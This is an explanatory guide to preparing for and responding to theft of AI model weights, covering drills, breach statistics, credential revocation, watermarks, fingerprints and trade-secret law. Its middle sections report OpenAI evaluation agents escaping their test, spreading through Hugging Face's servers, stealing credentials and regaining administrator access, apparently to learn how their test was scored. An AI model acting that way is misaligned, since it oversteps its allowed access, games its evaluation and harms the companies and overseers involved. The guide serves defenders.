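| 07:00 | About 7 GB of unexplained data has left through the three regions since 21:00, and one region's records have a 40-minute gap | Does the firm treat the weights as stolen? |
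| 10:00 | An anonymous email demands $2 million and includes a small piece of a weight file | Who may reply, and how does the firm check that the piece is genuine? |
| 13:00 | A journalist asks for comment, and the sales director wants region 2 back | What must the team know before it reconnects? |

The missing region can't send more than 2 Mbit/s, so at most 0.6 GB left during the gap, and the total is no more than 7.6 GB. At 07:00, the weights would therefore not count as stolen under the playbook, whose threshold is 8.75 GB. But that threshold is a planning figure, and the team can't rule out theft, because the thief might have compressed the file further or taken the rest a week earlier. At 10:00 the team learns that the thief has at least part of the model. If it has already reassured its customers, it will have to correct what it told them.

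The exercise includes an extortion email because ransomware groups in IBM's survey most often pressured victims by threatening their reputation, in 41% of cases. It includes the bank because participants see the cost of an outage differently once a customer is on the phone.

An observer notes the time of each decision and who made it. The session ends with a list of repairs, each with an owner and a deadline. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends holding such exercises every quarter, each with a different type of incident. Four sessions a year would take this firm about 120 hours of staff time, which is modest for a company of 1,200 people.

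### Technical drills and what to measure

In a technical drill, staff use real systems to carry out a step, such as disconnecting a region, and time it. This tests whether they can do it, which discussion alone can't show. The hypothetical firm runs four of these drills.

The first drill is to cut one region's traffic on a quiet morning, with notice to customers. Each region sends about 1 Mbit/s at its busiest, so the other two would send at most 1.5 Mbit/s each, which is under their limits. The drill shows whether those two regions have enough processors to take over the work. It may also reveal that the firm's monitoring uses the same connection as its customers, so investigators couldn't see the region once it was disconnected.

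In the second exercise, staff replace every password and key that could open the store of model weights. They usually discover that some forgotten program contains an old password and stops working when the password changes. The exercise lets them find that program before an intrusion.

In the third drill, an investigator has to list everyone who read the weight file in the past 90 days. The fourth is an unannounced call to all three incident commanders on a Sunday.

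The firm already compares its time to detect and time to act with the length of a theft. Drills let it split time to act into time to decide, which ends when someone gives the order to disconnect, and time to contain, which runs from that order until data stops leaving.

The firm should judge itself by its slowest drill. Suppose it took 6, 9, 11 and 48 minutes to decide in four drills. The average is under 19 minutes, but the 48-minute drill was on a Sunday, which is when a careful thief would attack.

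Industry average response times are poor targets. Organisations in IBM's latest survey took 183 days on average to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). A firm that slow could lose its model weights even with tight egress limits.

### Common failures

Drills tend to expose the same few problems:

- Nobody with authority is reachable at the weekend, or the only person who may disconnect a model left the company in June.
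- The firm deleted the relevant logs to save money, or kept them where the intruder could erase them.
- The plan is on the company network, where ransomware can lock it and an intruder can read it.
- The firm keeps logs, but no alert is attached to them.

The last of these happened at Capital One, an American bank. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, a former employee of the bank's cloud provider got past a misconfigured firewall in March 2019, obtained temporary credentials and copied about 30 GB of data on more than 106 million people. Capital One had adopted NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and its logs recorded the intrusion, but it learned of the theft from an outsider. A plan therefore needs a public address for such warnings and someone to check it, including on weekends.

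### Evidence that preparation helps

The most widely quoted evidence comes from an annual survey that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts for IBM. Baker Donelson reports that attacks on AI systems made up 21% of breaches in the 2026 edition, up from 13% a year earlier. Of the organisations affected, 92% lacked proper controls on access to their AI, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). The most expensive type of attack was model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct its training data. It cost $6.07 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches.

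IBM traced most of these incidents to familiar weaknesses around the model. Compromised plug-ins, applications and programming interfaces caused 27%, and misconfigured cloud services caused another 27%. A firm that writes playbooks only for unusual attacks on models would be unprepared for the ordinary break-ins that come first.

The survey's clearest comparison of response plans is in an older edition, IBM (2023), which grouped breached organisations by whether they had a response team and whether they tested their plan.

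| Preparation | Days to identify | Days to contain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 216 | 90 | 306 |
| Response team only | 208 | 80 | 288 |
| Tested plan only | 196 | 62 | 258 |
| Both | 194 | 58 | 252 |

Testing the response plan was associated with a 48-day difference, compared with 18 days for having a response team. In the same survey, organisations with automated playbooks for ransomware contained it in 68 days, compared with 80 for the rest. Both results fit the idea that practice matters more than formal structure.

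But 22 days of the 54-day difference between the top and bottom rows come from identifying the breach sooner, before a response plan would normally be used. Rehearsals may have exposed gaps in monitoring, though it is at least as likely that companies that test their plans also have larger budgets and better staff, and would have done better anyway.

Estimates of how much planning and testing save vary widely. In IBM's 2022 survey, organisations with a response team and a regularly tested plan saved $2.66 million, according to Security Magazine. For 2023, Insurance Journal's *Average Cost of a Data Breach Has Reached an All-Time High* (2023) gives $1.49 million, while ASIS International's *How Proactive Incident Response Planning Reduces Breach Costs* (2023) gives $232,000 from the same survey. The larger 2023 figure compares organisations that did a lot of planning and testing with those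 that did little. The smaller one appears to compare the breach costs of organisations that planned with the overall average.

Newer editions add little on this point. The 30 cost factors in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* don't include response planning, although the report still advises companies to test their plans. The 2026 figure on response teams compares internal teams with external ones, so it doesn't measure the value of having a team.

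IBM acknowledges that the survey's sample isn't random, so margins of error don't apply, and that it probably leans towards organisations with mature security. It also acknowledges that nobody checked whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did. The costs are estimates by the people interviewed, and the analysis leaves out other characteristics of the organisations that might explain the results. IBM also sells security products and crisis services, and Baker Donelson, which urges companies to hold tabletop exercises, runs them for clients.

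Every organisation in the survey had suffered a breach, so the figures can't show how many breaches preparation stopped early. They also have little bearing on stolen weights. The 2025 edition covers breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records, and a weight file isn't made of records. Its cost categories include investigation, notification and lost customers, but not the value of a stolen model to a competitor.

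The hypothetical firm can get more relevant evidence from its own drills. If the firm needs 48 minutes to disconnect a region in January but only 12 in April, after giving the analyst authority to do it, it has cut 36 minutes from a theft that might last little more than three hours.

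## The first hours and days after a break-in

When a real alert comes, responders usually know about only one machine or account. They have to act before they know how the intruder got in or how far the intrusion has spread, because data stolen while they investigate can't be taken back. The work has seven steps.

1. Confirm that the alert has no innocent explanation, such as a planned release.
2. Preserve the evidence that would disappear first. Responders leave affected machines switched on to preserve their memory, and stop any program that deletes old logs. Full copies can wait until the machines are off the network.
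3. Cut off the exits by blocking all outbound traffic from the affected systems, except to a short list of approved addresses.
4. Revoke credentials, meaning every password, key and token (a temporary digital pass) that the intruder could have read.
5. Establish what the intruder reached and what left.
6. Remove the intruder's programs and accounts, and repair the weakness that let them in.
7. Rebuild whatever the firm can no longer trust, and reconnect it in stages.

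The steps overlap. If the investigators in step 5 find another compromised machine, the team has to go back to step 2 for that machine.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an intruder spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The intruder turned out to be a group of AI agents that had got out of a security evaluation at OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

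Investigators recovered records of about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, according to a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The daily figures below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Day in July | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up an outside base |
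| Friday 10 | 1,135 | Looking around |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out and cleaning up |

According to OpenAI's own report, the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's credentials happened at 04:38 UTC on the Saturday. The agents later went from running code on one machine to having administrator control across several clusters (groups of connected servers) in under 13 hours.

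Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals eventually revealed the break-in. Several of its security tools had raised alerts during the attack, but noze reports that nothing increased their severity as it should have. The security team cut the intruder's network access on Monday, and the last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC that day.

Hugging Face then closed the weakness, removed the intruder from its clusters and revoked the affected credentials. It began replacing other credentials as a precaution, and advised its users to replace theirs. It brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. It rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*.

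The investigation depended partly on logs that the agents had left on someone else's computer, which they used as a base. The team retrieved these logs while stopping the intrusion and matched them to Hugging Face's own records. Because much of the traffic was encoded, the team found only a quarter of the stolen secrets with a simple search of the logs. They found the rest after working out the encoding.

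### How the account changed

In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face reported that an intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data, and did not know which AI model was behind the attack.

On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the break-in. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this was when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

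The 27 July timeline narrowed the customer content accessed to five datasets, which appeared to hold challenges and solutions for security tests. A separate post-mortem issued the same day gave the number as three partial datasets. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face soon issued a correction saying that the agents had used a program that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal, but had not compromised Modal itself.

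In August, OpenAI reported that the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories belonging to Hugging Face. It said an agent had changed a private repository and proposed an edit that nobody merged, but according to noze's summary, Hugging Face had found no unauthorised changes in its own review.

The presumed motive also changed. Hugging Face had believed that the intruder wanted to steal test solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored.

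In late September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reported that stolen material, including access keys, had been available through a list of public web links for more than two months. Hugging Face had not known about the list, but it had revoked the keys in July, so the stolen keys no longer worked.

### No evidence of theft, and evidence of no theft

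In its first notice, Hugging Face reported that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets. How much that finding is worth depends on how hard the company had looked and what its logs recorded. The company also reported that it had verified its published software was clean by comparing it with fingerprints of the correct versions, a check that would have exposed a change even if the logs were missing.

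The difference can be expressed in numbers. Let p be the chance of a theft before anyone checks the logs, and d the chance that the logs would show a theft if there had been one. If the logs show nothing, the remaining chance of a theft is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose there is a 30% chance of theft before investigators search the logs. If the logs would reveal 95% of thefts, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 2%, but if they would reveal only 25%, the chance is still about 24%. In both cases, the firm could truthfully say "we found no evidence of theft".

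Hugging Face's network records showed no bulk extraction from an internal database that the intruder had read. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns against treating such a finding as proof that no data was taken.

To show that its weights did not leave, a firm needs either records covering every exit for the whole intrusion or a physical limit on how much data could have left. The hypothetical firm limits each of its three regions to 2 Mbit/s, so each can send at most 0.9 GB an hour, whatever happened to the logs. If an intrusion lasts more than about three and a quarter hours, the three regions together could send a compressed, 8.75 GB copy of the model, so the limits alone can't rule out its theft.

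### Revoking credentials in a planned order

Replacing passwords is useless while the intruder can read the new ones where they are stored. Responders therefore first cut off the intruder's access to that storage, then create the new passwords on machines the intruder never reached.

Responders then replace credentials, starting with those that can create others, such as administrator accounts on the login system. At Hugging Face, the intruder obtained a signing key that let it issue valid identity tokens. If the company had replaced only the stolen tokens, the intruder could have made new ones. Delinea, which sells products for managing such credentials, notes in *Every credential was a read* (2026) that replacing a signing key disrupts everything that relies on it, which is why teams put it off.

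Responders next change the keys to the most valuable assets, then the credentials for remote access, then those for ordinary staff accounts. They also need to end open sessions, because changing a password doesn't always log out someone who is already in.

Replacing keys in the wrong order can also cause an outage. If the hypothetical firm stops trusting its old signing key before it has signed the model with a new one, any inference server that restarts will not load the model. The firm should therefore sign a trusted copy of the model with the new key, send the new public key to the servers, and only then remove the old key. It should keep the route for new model versions closed until it has finished.

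The list of credentials to revoke should include every one the intruder could have read, not just those investigators saw in use. One stored object at Hugging Face held 136 keys, and the intruder read all of them at once. A company that revoked only the credentials found in the first search of the logs would have left three quarters of the stolen secrets working.

### Acting at once or watching first

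Responders who act immediately may close only one of an intruder's several ways in. This alerts the intruder, who can then hide better or destroy evidence. Watching for a few hours can reveal the other routes, so the team can close them together.

Watching an intruder is risky when the asset is a model. The hypothetical firm could lose up to 0.9 GB an hour through each region while it watches. The intruder may also intend to destroy the model. Fortune (2026) reported that the security company Sysdig had found a version of an AI-run ransomware attack that targeted trained models, which may have no backups.

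OpenAI's experience before the break-in at Hugging Face shows the risk of waiting to stop suspicious activity. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to a security evaluation, and the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, and two weeks later agents were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity behind a serious alert if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

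A firm should act at once if the intruder can reach its weights, training data or signing keys. Otherwise, it can watch the intruder if its lawyers agree and someone is ready to cut the connection. It can also block outbound transfers and keep recording what the intruder tries, though an intruder whose transfers have all stopped will probably guess that the firm has detected the break-in.

### One region or all three

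Disconnecting all of the hypothetical firm's regions costs $45,000 an hour, compared with $15,000 for one, and leaves customers with nowhere to send their requests.

The argument for a full shutdown is that the regions share a login system, so an intruder in one may already be in the others. At Hugging Face, a credential shared between clusters gave the intruder administrator control of two of them within one second, according to Delinea.

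Egress limits let the firm keep some regions connected while it investigates. It can disconnect the affected region, halve the limits on the other two, and spend an hour checking those two regions for the intruder. In that hour, they could together send out at most 0.9 GB, about a tenth of the compressed model. If the check finds any sign of the intruder, the incident commander disconnects them as well. A firm without such limits can't safely wait for the check and should disconnect everything.

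### Cleaning machines or rebuilding them

Cleaning a machine means finding and reversing whatever the intruder changed. It is quick if the changes are few and the records are good, and it lets working systems stay in service. Rebuilding means erasing the machine and installing a clean copy of its software. That takes longer, but the team doesn't have to find every change.

Hugging Face's responders rebuilt any system they had doubts about. The agents had scattered code from their security test across the company's systems, and the team struggled to tell it from rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Rob T. Lee, writing for the training organisation SANS, argues that rebuilding is better than reconstructing an attack from evidence that an AI partly invented. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-wrote, recommends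 infrastructure that staff replace rather than repair.

Rebuilding a compromised system does not close every way in. OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had compromised and had it running again early on 6 July. Less than two days later, agents were using it to reach the internet again. On 19 July, agents in another test found signing material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access.

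The company should rebuild any machine on which the intruder had administrator rights. It should clean other machines, rather than rebuild them, only if complete records show that the intruder made just a few minor changes. Before erasing any machine, it should copy the disk and memory. Rebuilding an inference server also requires a model file that the company can trust, and choosing that file is a separate problem.

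### When an AI model refuses to read the evidence

Hugging Face's investigators wanted AI models to help them interpret thousands of recorded actions. They first sent the logs over the internet to commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The logs contained real attack commands, and the models refused much of the work.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. Investigators ran it on Hugging Face's own machines and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. Running it there also meant that the stolen credentials in the logs were not sent outside the company.

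The refusals do protect other people. Someone who asks a model to explain an attack program may be a victim or an attacker who wants to know why it failed, and the provider sees the same text in both cases. The July attack is also evidence for safeguards, because OpenAI had switched some off for the test and believes the ones in its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. Hugging Face did not ask providers to drop their safeguards. But attackers can download open-weight models too, so a refusal may delay a defender more than a determined attacker.

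Providers can reduce the conflict by verifying defenders in advance and relaxing refusals for their accounts. SANS published Lee's objection that an exception process can't replace a model the team has already tested. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, 37 organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, formed the Open Secure AI Alliance. Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* describes the alliance as focused on standards, so it won't by itself help a team whose model refuses to analyse a log during an incident.

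A firm that relies on a hosted model should ask its provider before a break-in what it would allow a verified customer to do. The firm should also keep an open-weight model on a machine separate from its main network. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns against assuming that response tools will accept real attack material, so the firm can test both models with logs from its last outside security test. Investigators should check a model's conclusions against the original logs, because an intruder's text can mislead a model as well as a person.

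### Nights and weekends

About two thirds of the recorded actions in the Hugging Face case took place on the Saturday and Sunday. The agents went from one machine to control of several clusters in less than 13 hours, while an office that closes at 18:00 on Friday and opens at 09:00 on Monday is empty for 63 hours.

Excessive permissions contributed to the break-in, as did speed. Delinea points out that these permissions were the decisive weaknesses and that a human intruder could also have used them. Hugging Face concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026). An intruder that can try thousands of routes in a weekend is more likely to find one that somebody misconfigured years ago.

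Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or more than four full-time people before allowing for holidays and sickness. A firm of 1,200 people could afford that, but it wouldn't have solved Hugging Face's problem, because a night analyst also needs an alert that stands out. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying it had to connect "thousands of low-signal events" while the agent kept trying new paths. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

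Software can also limit the damage when nobody answers. OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation if the people it calls don't respond quickly. The hypothetical firm lets its software slow a region's traffic but not disconnect the region, so it could have the software halve the limit again every 15 minutes until somebody answers. After the first cut, to 1 Mbit/s, the region could send 112 MB in 15 minutes, then 56 MB, then 28 MB. The total would stay below 225 MB however long nobody answered. A false alarm would slow customers badly within an hour, so staff would have good reason to answer quickly.

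### The first day at the example firm

In this invented log, the firm follows its playbook for stolen weights after an alert early on a Sunday.

| Time | What the team knows | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 01:10 | Region 3 has sent data at its limit for 30 minutes | Software halves the limit and phones the analyst |
| 01:20 | No planned release explains the traffic, and someone opened the decoy file at 00:25 | The analyst declares a severity 2 incident |
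| 01:25 | Up to 0.56 GB has left region 3 since 00:40 | The analyst disconnects it, leaves its servers on and stops log deletion |
| 01:40 | Nobody has checked the other regions | The incident commander halves their limits, closes the weight store and allows an hour for checks |
| 02:10 | The cause is still unknown | The commander informs the chief executive and the lawyers |
| 02:30 | A hijacked maintenance account also logged in to region 1, and works in region 2 | The commander disables the account and disconnects both regions |
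| 03:10 | The account could read 60 passwords and keys | Engineers on clean laptops replace all 60, starting with the login system |
| 05:10 | The exits are closed | Investigators copy memory and logs, then analyse them with a local model |
| 07:10 | About 0.8 GB of unexplained data left overnight | The commander doesn't yet treat the weights as stolen, but keeps all regions offline |
| 13:00 | The account's first odd login was nine days earlier | Investigators compare each day's outbound total with the answers on record |
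| 15:30 | Another 0.9 GB a day had left unexplained, making 8.9 GB in all | The commander treats the weights as stolen and tells the lawyers |
| Monday 01:10 | Region 2 is running on rebuilt servers | The chief executive reopens it at half its usual limit |

The decision at 07:10 was reasonable given one night's data, but the intrusion had lasted nine days. If the firm had told customers that morning that its weights were safe, it would have had to retract the statement by the afternoon. It could safely have said that it had found no sign that a complete copy had left overnight and was still checking earlier records.

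The outage cost about $1 million, and the intruder may have the model anyway. The overnight alarm went off only because the intruder became impatient and used a region's full limit. Over the previous nine days, each region had sent about 0.3 GB a day more than its customers received, or 15% above its normal traffic, without coming near the limit. The firm already had both figures, and if it had compared them every morning, it could have found the intruder after the first day, when less than 1 GB had left.

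## What a firm can still do once its weights are gone

At 15:30 on Sunday, the hypothetical firm decided to treat its weights as stolen. It can still affect how much the thief gains from them. That depends first on what the thief needs to run the model.

### What the thief has and still needs

The weights fill 140 GB of memory, so they just fit on two AI chips with 80 GB each, which anyone can rent by the hour. They fit on one chip at four bits per weight. A frontier model with 1.8 trillion parameters would need at least 45 such chips for the weights alone. That is out of reach for most hobbyists, but not for a company or a state.

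The thief also needs code to run the model. Free software can run most of the common designs, and a firm that adapted somebody else's model has probably kept that model's design. A frontier developer with an unusual architecture has a little more protection, because the thief would have to rebuild the missing software.

If the thief compressed the weights to get them out, the model needs further training before it works properly. Brown and colleagues repaired their 1.5-billion-parameter model with one billion tokens of text, about 0.01% of its original training data. They gave the same training to a model with random weights, which then scored 25.6% on a test with four options per question, about the same as guessing. Nearly all of the repaired model's knowledge therefore came from the compressed weights.

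Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Eight AI chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would finish in a day and a half. A larger model might need more text, and the thief needs an engineer who has trained models before. Even so, the firm should assume somebody will have a working copy within weeks.

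### Protecting the service that is still running

A thief can practise attacks on a private copy before trying them on the real service. If a bank screens payments with the model, for example, the thief can feed invented payments to the copy until some pass, then try those at the bank. The first fraudulent payment may well succeed, in which case neither the bank nor the firm that lost the weights will see the failed attempts that often give an attacker away.

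The firm should assume that the thief knows how to get around every safeguard inside the model, such as its trained refusals. Safeguards outside the model are less exposed, including identity checks on customers, limits on requests per account, and filters that inspect prompts and answers on separate machines. The firm can tighten these within days. It should also check where it kept the filters, because an intruder who could read the weights on an inference server could have read a filter on the same machine. A bank that uses the model should add rules that don't depend on it, such as a delay on large payments to new recipients.

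Replacing the model takes longer and may achieve less than the firm hopes, because a new version trained from the same starting point will probably share many of the old one's weaknesses. To measure the overlap, the firm's testers can use their full access to the old model to collect, say, 500 prompts that defeat it, then try them on the replacement. An early release would do little good if 400 still work, but the firm has a strong reason to bring the release forward if only 30 do. It still shouldn't skip its usual tests to save two weeks, since a rushed model can have worse faults than the stolen one.

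### Marking the weights before a theft

Stolen models do sometimes surface. In 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. It turned out to be a proprietary model that its developer had shared privately for early access, according to Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*

An owner who can download a suspect file can compare its numbers with the original. The comparison may show whose model it is, but not which of the owner's copies leaked. A forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights, can show that if the owner gives each copy a different one. The method that Brown and colleagues tested works as follows:

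1. The owner writes a payload of 128 bits that records when and where the copy was made, such as a particular server in region 3.
2. An error-correcting code adds check bits, so that the owner can still read the payload if some bits change.
3. The owner picks weights at random within one layer and spreads the code bits across them, moving each weight very slightly up or down in a secret pattern.
4. Using one batch of text, the owner calculates the direction in which further training would push the layer, and removes any part of the mark that lies along it. Later training then disturbs the mark less.
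5. To read the mark, the owner combines the same weights according to the secret pattern, recovers the bits and corrects the errors.

The size of each change is γ = 6σ/√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights (how widely they vary) and R is the number of weights the owner selects. When the owner multiplies each selected weight by its sign in the secret pattern and adds up the results, the mark contributes R × γ = 6σ√R. The weights' own values mostly cancel out, leaving noise of about σ√R, so the mark is six times as strong as the noise. With 10,000 weights, each changes by 6% of σ, which should have little effect on the model's answers.

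Embedding the mark took 0.1 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip with the model already loaded. After Brown and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and the error correction recovered the whole payload.

The watermark test was mild. Brown and colleagues marked a single layer, assumed that others would behave similarly, and didn't test the mark against anyone deliberately trying to remove it. When they repaired a compressed model, they used about 800 times as much text as in the watermark test, so a thief who repaired a heavily compressed stolen copy would disturb the mark far more than the test did.

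The error correction also has little margin. The code they chose has 511 bits, of which 64 are check bits, and can correct about seven errors. An error rate of 3% across all 511 bits would mean about 15 errors. The payload survived either because the true rate was lower or because they used a shortened version of the code. A firm would be safer with another standard code of the same length, which holds 130 bits of payload and corrects 55 errors, or almost 11%.

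For the hypothetical firm, watermarking its five stored copies would take less than a minute of computing. Each marked file differs slightly from the others, so the firm would have to sign each one separately and keep a record of which is which. If the firm hadn't marked its weights by that Sunday, watermarking could help only with a later theft.

### Recognising a model without a mark

A fingerprint identifies a model by how it behaves or by patterns in its weights. Many fingerprints rely on features the model already has, so the owner can take one from its own copy after the theft. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that methods that examine a suspect model's weights or internal calculations are much more reliable than those that only ask it questions, because a model's answers vary more than its weights do.

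Investigators can be misled even with full access. Some methods run the same texts through two models and compare their representations, the internal numbers each model computes from each text. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a common similarity score could reach 0.976 out of 1 for two unrelated sets of random numbers. The cause was a statistical bias that appears when there are few texts and many numbers per text, and correcting it lowered the score to 0.001.

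The correction didn't fix the method. Seven models from separate training runs still had an average similarity of 0.69. In REEF, an established fingerprint of this kind, only scores below 0.5 are a sign that two models are unrelated. Models trained on similar text seem to represent it in similar ways. Tang and colleagues propose measuring how the representation changes from one layer to the next, and report that this separates related from unrelated models even after fine-tuning, pruning (deleting some of the weights) or merging with another model.

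If a thief offers the stolen model as an online service, the owner can't inspect its weights and has to identify it from its answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) does this by looking for shared mistakes, as examiners do when they suspect cheating. It uses multiple-choice questions that the original model reliably gets wrong in an unusual way. In one illustration with 40 such questions, a related model gave the same answer as the original to 39 and an unrelated model to 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the method recognised 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly matched 1% of unrelated ones.

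A 1% error rate is a problem for a firm that searches widely. Suppose it tests 1,000 online services, one of which runs the stolen model. About ten of the others would match by mistake, so any single match would have only about a one in 12 chance of being the right one. Because the hypothetical firm adapted its model from another, a test for shared ancestry could also match every other model descended from the same original. The firm would need questions that its own version answers differently from the original.

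A firm can also train a fingerprint into the model before release. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes PROSE, which gives the model a private way of organising its answers on certain subjects. It confirmed ownership in all 57 cases tested, with no false matches among the unmarked models. But a model trained on the marked model's answers can pick up the same pattern, so a match doesn't prove that anyone stole the weights.

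| Method | Access to the suspect | Possible after the theft? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic watermark (Brown and colleagues) | Weights | No | Nobody has tested it against deliberate removal |
| Layer-by-layer changes (Tang and colleagues) | Weights | Yes | Doesn't show which copy leaked |
| Shared mistakes (Zhang and colleagues) | Questions and answers | Yes | Assumes that the host isn't trying to evade it |
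| PROSE (*The Shape of Ownership*) | Questions and answers | No | Also matches models trained on the original's answers |

A thief has an incentive to evade fingerprints. Nasery and colleagues tested ten question-based fingerprints against a host who tried to evade them. The host defeated eight of them on every query and the other two on 94% and 65% of queries, while keeping the model useful to ordinary customers. The test didn't include the newer methods in the table, but a firm shouldn't assume they would do better.

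Question-based fingerprints can still catch someone careless. In 2024 the developers of Llama3-V withdrew it after members of the public used such tests to show that it derived from another team's model. Against a careful thief, a match is best used as grounds for asking a court to allow an inspection of the weights. *iSeal* (2025) argues that such access is impractical, because a company could falsely claim ownership of a rival's model to steal it. Having a neutral expert examine both sets of weights in private would reduce that risk, but the owner would first have to persuade a judge that the suspicion is serious.

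### Trade secrets, emergency orders and takedowns

Weights can qualify as a trade secret, which US law defines as information that is valuable because it isn't generally known and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. Because of the second condition, a firm's lawsuit may depend on decisions it made long before the theft. It would help if the firm could show, for example, that only nine engineers could request the weight file, that each request needed a colleague's approval, and that it recorded every read. Confidentiality agreements and clear labels on files would help too. Leaving an old checkpoint in a folder open to all 1,200 staff would weaken the firm's case.

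The owner needs to act quickly because weights that become generally known are no longer a trade secret. It can ask for a temporary order forbidding a suspect from using the weights or passing them on. If the suspect would probably ignore such an order, the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows a court, in extraordinary circumstances, to have officers seize the material without warning. The owner has to say what to seize and roughly where it is. The court must hold a hearing within seven days, and an owner who obtains a wrongful seizure may have to pay damages. This could work against a departing engineer with the file on a laptop, but not against an unknown intruder, and the hypothetical firm doesn't yet know who has its weights.

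If the weights appear on a public website, a takedown notice is quicker than a lawsuit. US copyright law shields a website from liability for what users upload if it removes a file promptly after a notice. The uploader can dispute the notice, and the site may then restore the file after about two weeks unless the owner sues. It is also doubtful whether copyright covers weights, since a training program, not a human author, produces the numbers. Many websites will remove the file anyway to avoid a dispute.

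Meta sent takedown notices after its LLaMA weights leaked in 2023, and the code-sharing site GitHub removed a popular program for downloading the model. But the torrents had no central host to notify, so the notices did little to keep the model from anyone who wanted it for private use. Within days of the leak, programmers had the smaller versions running on laptops.

Companies were more cautious. Meta's licence for LLaMA allowed only research, and other groups trained imitations such as OpenLLaMA so that businesses could legally use a similar model. Legal threats therefore seem to have limited overt commercial use for a few months, though the licence alone might have had the same effect. In July 2023 Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, under terms that allowed most companies to use it.

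### What happened in the Linwei Ding case

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, shows more fully what the courts can do, though he took documents rather than weights. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another, Zhisuan.

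Google locked an employee out of its network in late 2023, after learning that he had presented his own company to investors in China. He had started uploading the stolen files about a year and a half earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that prosecutors also said he had asked a former intern to swipe his badge at Google's offices while he was abroad.

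At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents weren't trade secrets because Google hadn't taken reasonable measures to protect them. More than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the 105 documents. In closing, the defence said that some had no confidentiality notice and that some of the information was already public in patents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The lawyers also said that Ding had never used, transferred or sold any of it.

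In January 2026 the jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts, seven of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The verdict suggests that "reasonable measures" can fall well short of the best available, though juries don't give reasons. Defence lawyers also spent part of the trial attacking Google's labelling system, which a firm can avoid with fairly little effort by labelling its files properly.

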